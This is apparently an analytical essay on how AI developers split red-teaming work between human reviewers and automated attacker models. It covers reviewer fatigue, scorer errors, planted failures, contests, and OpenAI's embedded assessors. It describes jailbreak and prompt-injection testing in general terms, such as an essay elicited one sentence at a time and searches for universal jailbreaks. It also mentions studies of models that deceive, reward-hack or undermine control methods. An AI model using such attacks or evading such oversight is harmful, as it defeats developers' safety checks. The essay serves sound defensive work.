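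If the supervisor reruns the campaign with the same attacker model and scorer, she will probably get more transcripts with the same gaps. Matching results may make her more confident without giving her much new information.

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people supervise attacker models. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that research on human oversight has mostly concerned conventional AI rather than agents. The studies of coding and browsing agents are closer to red teaming than the cockpit studies are, but both are small, and their participants checked whether an agent had done what they wanted. A red-team reviewer has to judge whether an attack succeeded, which may make her more suspicious from the start.

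### When approvals become training data

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. This position paper draws on other people's research and treats some of the evidence for lasting mental effects as preliminary.

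Mitchell and colleagues' argument about training goes further than the studies of attention. Suppose a tired overseer approves an agent's plan because the summary sounds confident. If the developer counts the approval as a success and trains the agent on it, the agent learns to write confident summaries, which make the next plan harder to judge. They present this feedback loop as a possibility that nobody has measured.

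A red team could create a similar loop by training its scorer on supervisors' decisions. If the scorer wrongly passes an essay and a supervisor confirms the decision without reading the essay properly, the essay becomes a training example of a harmless reply. The retrained scorer will pass more essays like it, and an attacker model trained with that scorer will get no reward for eliciting them. The next campaign will show fewer successes, and the supervisor may conclude that the chatbot has become safer.

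Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that following an agent through a long series of actions is harder than judging a search result, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The coding experiment partly supports the objection. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had actually performed. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but people can evidently get better within a single session. A red-team supervisor has less chance to improve, because she seldom learns which failures she missed.

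Better explanations and records may not solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they help, but warn that explanations can also increase misplaced trust. The browsing-agent study supports this warning: its new display made people faster and more confident, but no more accurate.

They also reject the idea that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Relying on that idea in red teaming would be circular, because developers attack their models partly to find out how well aligned the models are. They can't assume the answer when deciding how carefully to check the results.

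### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. The article doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what is asked of them.

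Article 14 probably doesn't apply to the supervisor of an attacker model. It covers high-risk systems in use, such as software that marks exams or screens job applicants, and an attacker model that a company runs internally to test a chatbot would not normally count as high-risk. If the company were testing exam-marking software, the article would require that someone be able to oversee the marking, but it would not require anyone to reread the attacks the scorer had passed.

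Article 55 is more relevant because it requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't mention automation bias among the people who review the tests. A company could choose to hold its reviewers to Article 14's standard, but awareness of the bias alone may do little to prevent it. Participants in the coding experiment knew that the automatic check was incomplete and still missed most of the hidden defects.

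## Ways to divide the work between people and attacker models

Companies can automate only part of their red teaming. In their essay on red-team automation, Zhang and colleagues object that the debate often treats fully manual and fully automated work as the only options. They think developers should judge a tool by how it affects people's proficiency, their agency and the adaptability of the work.

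Proficiency means skill at attacking. A tool could build it by introducing new red teamers to harmful material gradually, starting with the mildest. Agency means having a say in what to test and making decisions that affect the outcome. Adaptability means responding to new products and local circumstances, which a standard set of attacks may not fit.

Zhang and colleagues base their warning on content moderation. Many platforms came to see human moderators as too expensive and tried to automate the work. The moderators who remained had to keep up with a faster process without more support, which may have contributed to high turnover and lawsuits. Zhang and colleagues also argue that portraying moderators mainly as victims encouraged companies to automate their jobs instead of improving them.

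This is a useful warning about management, but moderators have to deal with whatever users post, while a red team decides how many attacks to run and can limit how much its members read. The essay also contains no measurements of red teamers using the kinds of tool it recommends.

The best argument for automating much more of the work is that training uses up attacks faster than people can write them. Someone who writes 40 attacks a day for 220 days a year produces 8,800. If a training run needed a million attacks, 114 people would have to spend a year playing malicious roles to write them, and the defender would learn to resist many of the attacks before the writers finished.

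Training on machine-written attacks appears to work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks. It reports that, on its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, the model failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

This argument is about the supply of training examples, but discovering a failure takes far fewer attacks. OpenAI needed people to notice GPT-4o imitating its users only a few times before it could build a test for the behavior. A company can therefore let a model write almost all the training attacks and still pay people to look for failures.

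### Human inventions and machine variations

Suppose a red teamer finds that a homework chatbot will write an essay if the user asks for one sentence at a time. She gives the conversation to a model, which writes 500 variations with different subjects and excuses. The developer then trains the chatbot to refuse the original request and tests it on the variations. If 300 still work, the chatbot has learned to recognise the original conversation but is still vulnerable to the same type of attack.

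A red teamer can invent the attack herself and use a model to reword it. She still has to study the chatbot's replies, but she is spared the rewording, which is repetitive and can add to her fatigue. This division should protect her skill better than supervising a fully automated campaign, although nobody has measured whether it does. She still has to play the malicious role long enough to invent the attack.

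There is better evidence that the arrangement produces useful attacks. Human examples made the attacks from Beutel and colleagues' model more varied. According to Reflection, Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, on techniques from its public contests. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI can have its automated system imitate tactics the company sees outsiders using.

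The main limitation of having people invent attacks and a model vary them is that the variations tend to stay close to the originals. If people invent ten attacks a month, 5,000 variations may still cover only ten failure types. Relying on people for every new attack also leaves some of the model's ability unused, since the attacker model in the Atlas project found strategies that had appeared in neither OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign nor outside reports.

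### Human goals and machine search

A company can get more from an attacker model by having people choose the harms and build the scenarios while the model searches for attacks. GPT-Red works this way, as does the commercial agent that Dheekonda and colleagues built. They argue that red teamers spend more time assembling software than probing the target, and say the agent cuts weeks of work to hours. They work for the company that makes the agent. In their case study, they attacked a Meta model without writing any code, but the study doesn't show whether experienced people would have found different failures.

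People get little practice interpreting a model's behaviour this way unless they read the attacks that nearly worked. Dheekonda and colleagues' agent gives them some opportunity to do so, since an operator can tell it to concentrate on areas where the target partly complied.

A quick precaution would be to have people use the product before they write scenarios for it. Someone who spends an hour chatting with the homework helper as a struggling pupil might think of a harm that isn't on anyone's list. The experience would also make the attacker model's results easier to interpret.

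### Leaving the most distressing topics to the model

Companies could also divide the work by subject, with a model handling attacks that involve topics such as child abuse and suicide, and people handling fraud, privacy and bias. This would spare people the most upsetting role-playing, though they would still have to read some of the transcripts.

Reflection's account of testing its Beam model suggests that attacker models may only partly relieve people of work on difficult subjects. The company used attacker models in some categories of harm, and its safety team read the violations they produced. But the outside red teamers it hired worked on all 13 categories on their list, including child safety, suicide and sexual crimes, so automation seems to have added to the human work on these subjects without replacing it.

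The drawback is that people lose practice in the areas where a mistake could do the most damage. A child-protection specialist might recognise grooming in a conversation that has no explicit sentences, while a scorer looking for sexual content would pass it. Reflection developed its child-safety prompts with subject experts and tested only text that the law allowed.

Zhang and colleagues' concern for agency suggests letting red teamers decide which topics to hand over to attacker models. One red teamer may find racist abuse unbearable but have no trouble with content about self-harm, and a colleague may feel the opposite. A company could pay a few willing specialists to write occasional attacks on the topics nobody else wants and to read a sample of the models' results. These specialists should have the protections that anyone exposed to such material should have. No study has tested whether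 dividing the work by topic reduces distress.

### Scheduled attacks without the machine

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996) reports the best-known experiment on returning work to people. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants use a flight simulator for three half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engines, and they had to notice when the computer failed. Everyone noticed few of the failures in the first 40 minutes.

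Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the computer took over again. Afterwards, they detected significantly more of the computer's failures than people who had left it in charge throughout. The improvement was similar whether everyone in a group took over at the same point or only those who had been doing badly did.

This is good evidence that a short spell of manual work can restore attention over the next 40 minutes, but weak evidence about keeping a skill for years. A red team could apply the result by having reviewers attack the chatbot themselves for a while before they read the scorer's decisions. Protecting skill would take longer sessions throughout the year, and their ideal frequency is unknown. Since pilots lost some of their thinking skills after four months without flying, one session a year is probably not enough.

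Red teamers should attack before they see the attacker model's results, or they may copy its best attacks. They should also use the newest model, since old tactics go out of date. Beginners may need many more hours of practice than veterans. More than half of the people interviewed for *Organization Matters* had less than a year's red-teaming experience, so they may still have been learning the skills that practice is supposed to preserve.

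Practice sessions for human red teamers are an easy target for budget cuts because many of their findings will duplicate the attacker model's. The duplicates have some value, since the overlap between two independent lists of failures helps to estimate how many are still unfound. But a manager who counts only new findings will see an expensive session that found little.

### Known failures in the review queue

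Airports use *threat image projection* to keep screeners alert and to measure how many threats they miss. The software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether they caught the fake.

A red team could also add known mistakes to the transcripts its reviewers check. Suppose a reviewer's monthly sample contains 475 transcripts that the scorer passed, one of which is probably a mistake. The company adds 25 real conversations in which the chatbot wrote an essay, and labels them as failed attacks. About 5% of the sample is now mislabeled, instead of 0.2%, and the company knows where most of the mistakes are.

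If she catches 18 of the 25, her estimated catch rate is 72%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 86%, so one month's result is only a rough guide. After a year with 300 planted failures and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 67% to 77%.

The catch rate also helps the company interpret a sample in which she finds no real mistakes. If her catch rate is 72%, the scorer is unlikely to have wrongly passed more than about 86 of the month's 10,000 transcripts. If it is 52%, the limit is about 120. Without planted failures, the company would have to guess which limit was closer.

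Planting failures should also improve a reviewer's attention, but the evidence is indirect and comes from visual search experiments. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they were told whether each answer was right. This helped them keep finding targets when they became rare again. A red team might therefore do better starting each review with a short practice set than spreading all the planted failures through the sample. Nobody appears to have tested either method on people who review attacks.

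A company that tests reviewers with planted transcripts can plant only failures it already knows about. A reviewer might get very good at spotting essays written one sentence at a time and still miss a new problem, so her catch rate would overstate her ability. Using failures that other people discovered recently would help. The company should also count her false alarms, because someone who flags every transcript would have a perfect catch rate. It also has to remove the planted transcripts before using any reviewed data for training, or it would teach the scorer that finished essays are harmless.

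### Recurring contests and bug bounties

Public contests keep many people in practice without a company having to employ them. According to Reflection, Gray Swan built its prompt injection contest with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and held it six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection has also joined other developers in sponsoring a three-week bug bounty, which pays people to break AI agents in the software that customers use.

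Repeating red teaming matters because each exercise captures a model's risks at one moment, a limitation OpenAI acknowledged in 2024. A regular contest also gives people a reason to keep up with new models, and it brings in attackers who have no stake in a successful launch.

People in public red-teaming contests usually look for whatever wins prizes. A contest about leaking private data won't reward someone who notices that an agent is condescending to older users. Organisers can offer prizes for unexpected harms, as the DEF CON organisers did for faults in a model's documentation, but they then need judges who can assess unfamiliar reports. Some subjects also don't suit public contests, because it would be dangerous to share a successful method of getting a model's help with biological weapons.

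Contests also do little to improve employees' skills unless the company lets them take part. A company that replaced its red teamers with an annual contest would have few employees who could interpret the many reports it received.

### What OpenAI and Reflection disclose

The two companies' published accounts show that developers combine several of these arrangements. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. Expert staff and outside testers also looked for gaps, and the company planned to continue automated red teaming after release.

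OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a similar mix of human and automated testing. The company reran jailbreaks from earlier tests and used its latest attacker models to look for new ones. It also ran internal and external jailbreak testing and checked how the model responded to difficult requests written by human red teamers. The overview doesn't report how many hours people spent or which failures only they found, so readers can't tell from it whether human work is shrinking or what would be lost by cutting it further.

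Reflection reports that two outside firms spent 1,500 hours red teaming Beam and its earlier versions. The company's internal exercise included more than 2,000 attack attempts in 96 hours, guided by a list of 19 kinds of attack. Reflection doesn't separate human findings from automated ones either.

Reflection also checked one of its automated scorers against people. Three people independently labelled 600 replies by whether the model had answered, refused or done something else. The scorer matched the majority label on 91.5% of the replies and disagreed on about 51. This is a sensible check, but a sample of 600 can easily miss rare mistakes.

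Outside teams can catch problems because they bring different tests. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing before release since GPT-4. One outside team, SecureBio, tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with some safeguards switched off. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) reports that the model rarely refused requests in a test of whether it would help people evade biological screening, and that earlier models had refused more often under similar conditions.

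After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in one layer of protection. The whole assessment took less than three weeks. This case is a good argument for using independent testers, but not necessarily for having them attack by hand, because the finding came from a prepared benchmark.

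### Outsiders inside the company

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the organisations as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors mainly examine whether OpenAI's models and monitoring are safe, which is a broader task than red teaming.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they detect deception and reward hacking.

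A supervisor who audits transcripts checks the scorer's decisions, but someone also has to ask whether the company is running the right tests. Automated red teaming lacks this role, which is close to Transluce's. An outsider is better placed to say that the company isn't running the right tests, particularly if managers have stopped one because they disliked its results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier in development, including when the company uses the model internally.

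How much the assessors can achieve depends on their access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits of its work, which should help readers judge the results. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable when the weakness is dangerous.

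Neither the Apollo Research nor the Transluce pilot is meant to measure whether OpenAI's red teamers are keeping their skills. Embedded assessors could measure this fairly easily by planting failures in review queues or watching the red teamers do an exercise unaided.

### Dividing 1,000 hours

Suppose a company runs one automated campaign a month and has 1,000 human hours a year. That is two-thirds of the hours Reflection bought from outside firms for one model. The table shows one way to divide that time between looking for new harms, practising without the attacker model and auditing transcripts that the scorer passed.

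| Use | Hours | What they pay for | What is left if the company halves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harms | 460 | 23 outsiders for 20 hours each | 11 outsiders |
| Unaided practice | 240 | Four hours a month for each of five red teamers | Four hours every two months |
| Audit | 300 | 500 transcripts a month, 25 of them planted | 250 transcripts a month, 12 of them planted |

The outsiders might be teachers, parents, pupils and speakers of different languages. If each has a 10% chance of noticing a particular harm, the chance that at least one of them does is

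1 − (1 − 0.1)^23 ≈ 91%

With 11 people, the chance that at least one of them notices the harm falls to 69%. For a harm that each person has only a 2% chance of noticing, the cut reduces the chance from 37% to 20%. The loss could be larger than these averages, because some harms may be visible only to speakers of one language. If the company drops the only Welsh speaker, it may have no chance of noticing that the chatbot marks correct Welsh spelling as wrong.

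In the audit, suppose the scorer wrongly passes 20 of 10,000 transcripts each month, all for the same reason, and the reviewer recognises 70% of the mistakes she reads. With the full 300 hours, she has about a 49% chance each month of catching at least one, so she would take about two months on average to find the problem. Halving her hours cuts the monthly chance to 29% and extends the average wait to three and a half months. The longer wait matters a great deal if pupils are already using the chatbot, but little if its release is a year away.

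Nobody can similarly quantify the value of the practice. Five people are too few for anyone to detect a modest decline in skill, so cutting their hours might seem harmless until the attacker model couldn't handle a new product or the experienced red teamers left.

Spending all 1,000 hours on the audit would raise the monthly chance of catching the scorer's mistake to about 90%, but the reviewer would still not see any attack that the attacker model never tried. Spending all the hours on new harms would leave the company unaware of how often its scorer was wrong. The budget also leaves out the 240 successes the scorer flags each month, which would take another 144 hours a year to read in full.

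A company with less time could leave half the practice sessions without an assigned goal, so that red teamers keep their skills while looking for new harms. The red teamers would be a poor substitute for the Welsh speaker, but they could notice other things. The company could also move hours during the year, spending more on outsiders before it launches a new product and more on the audit after it changes the scorer.
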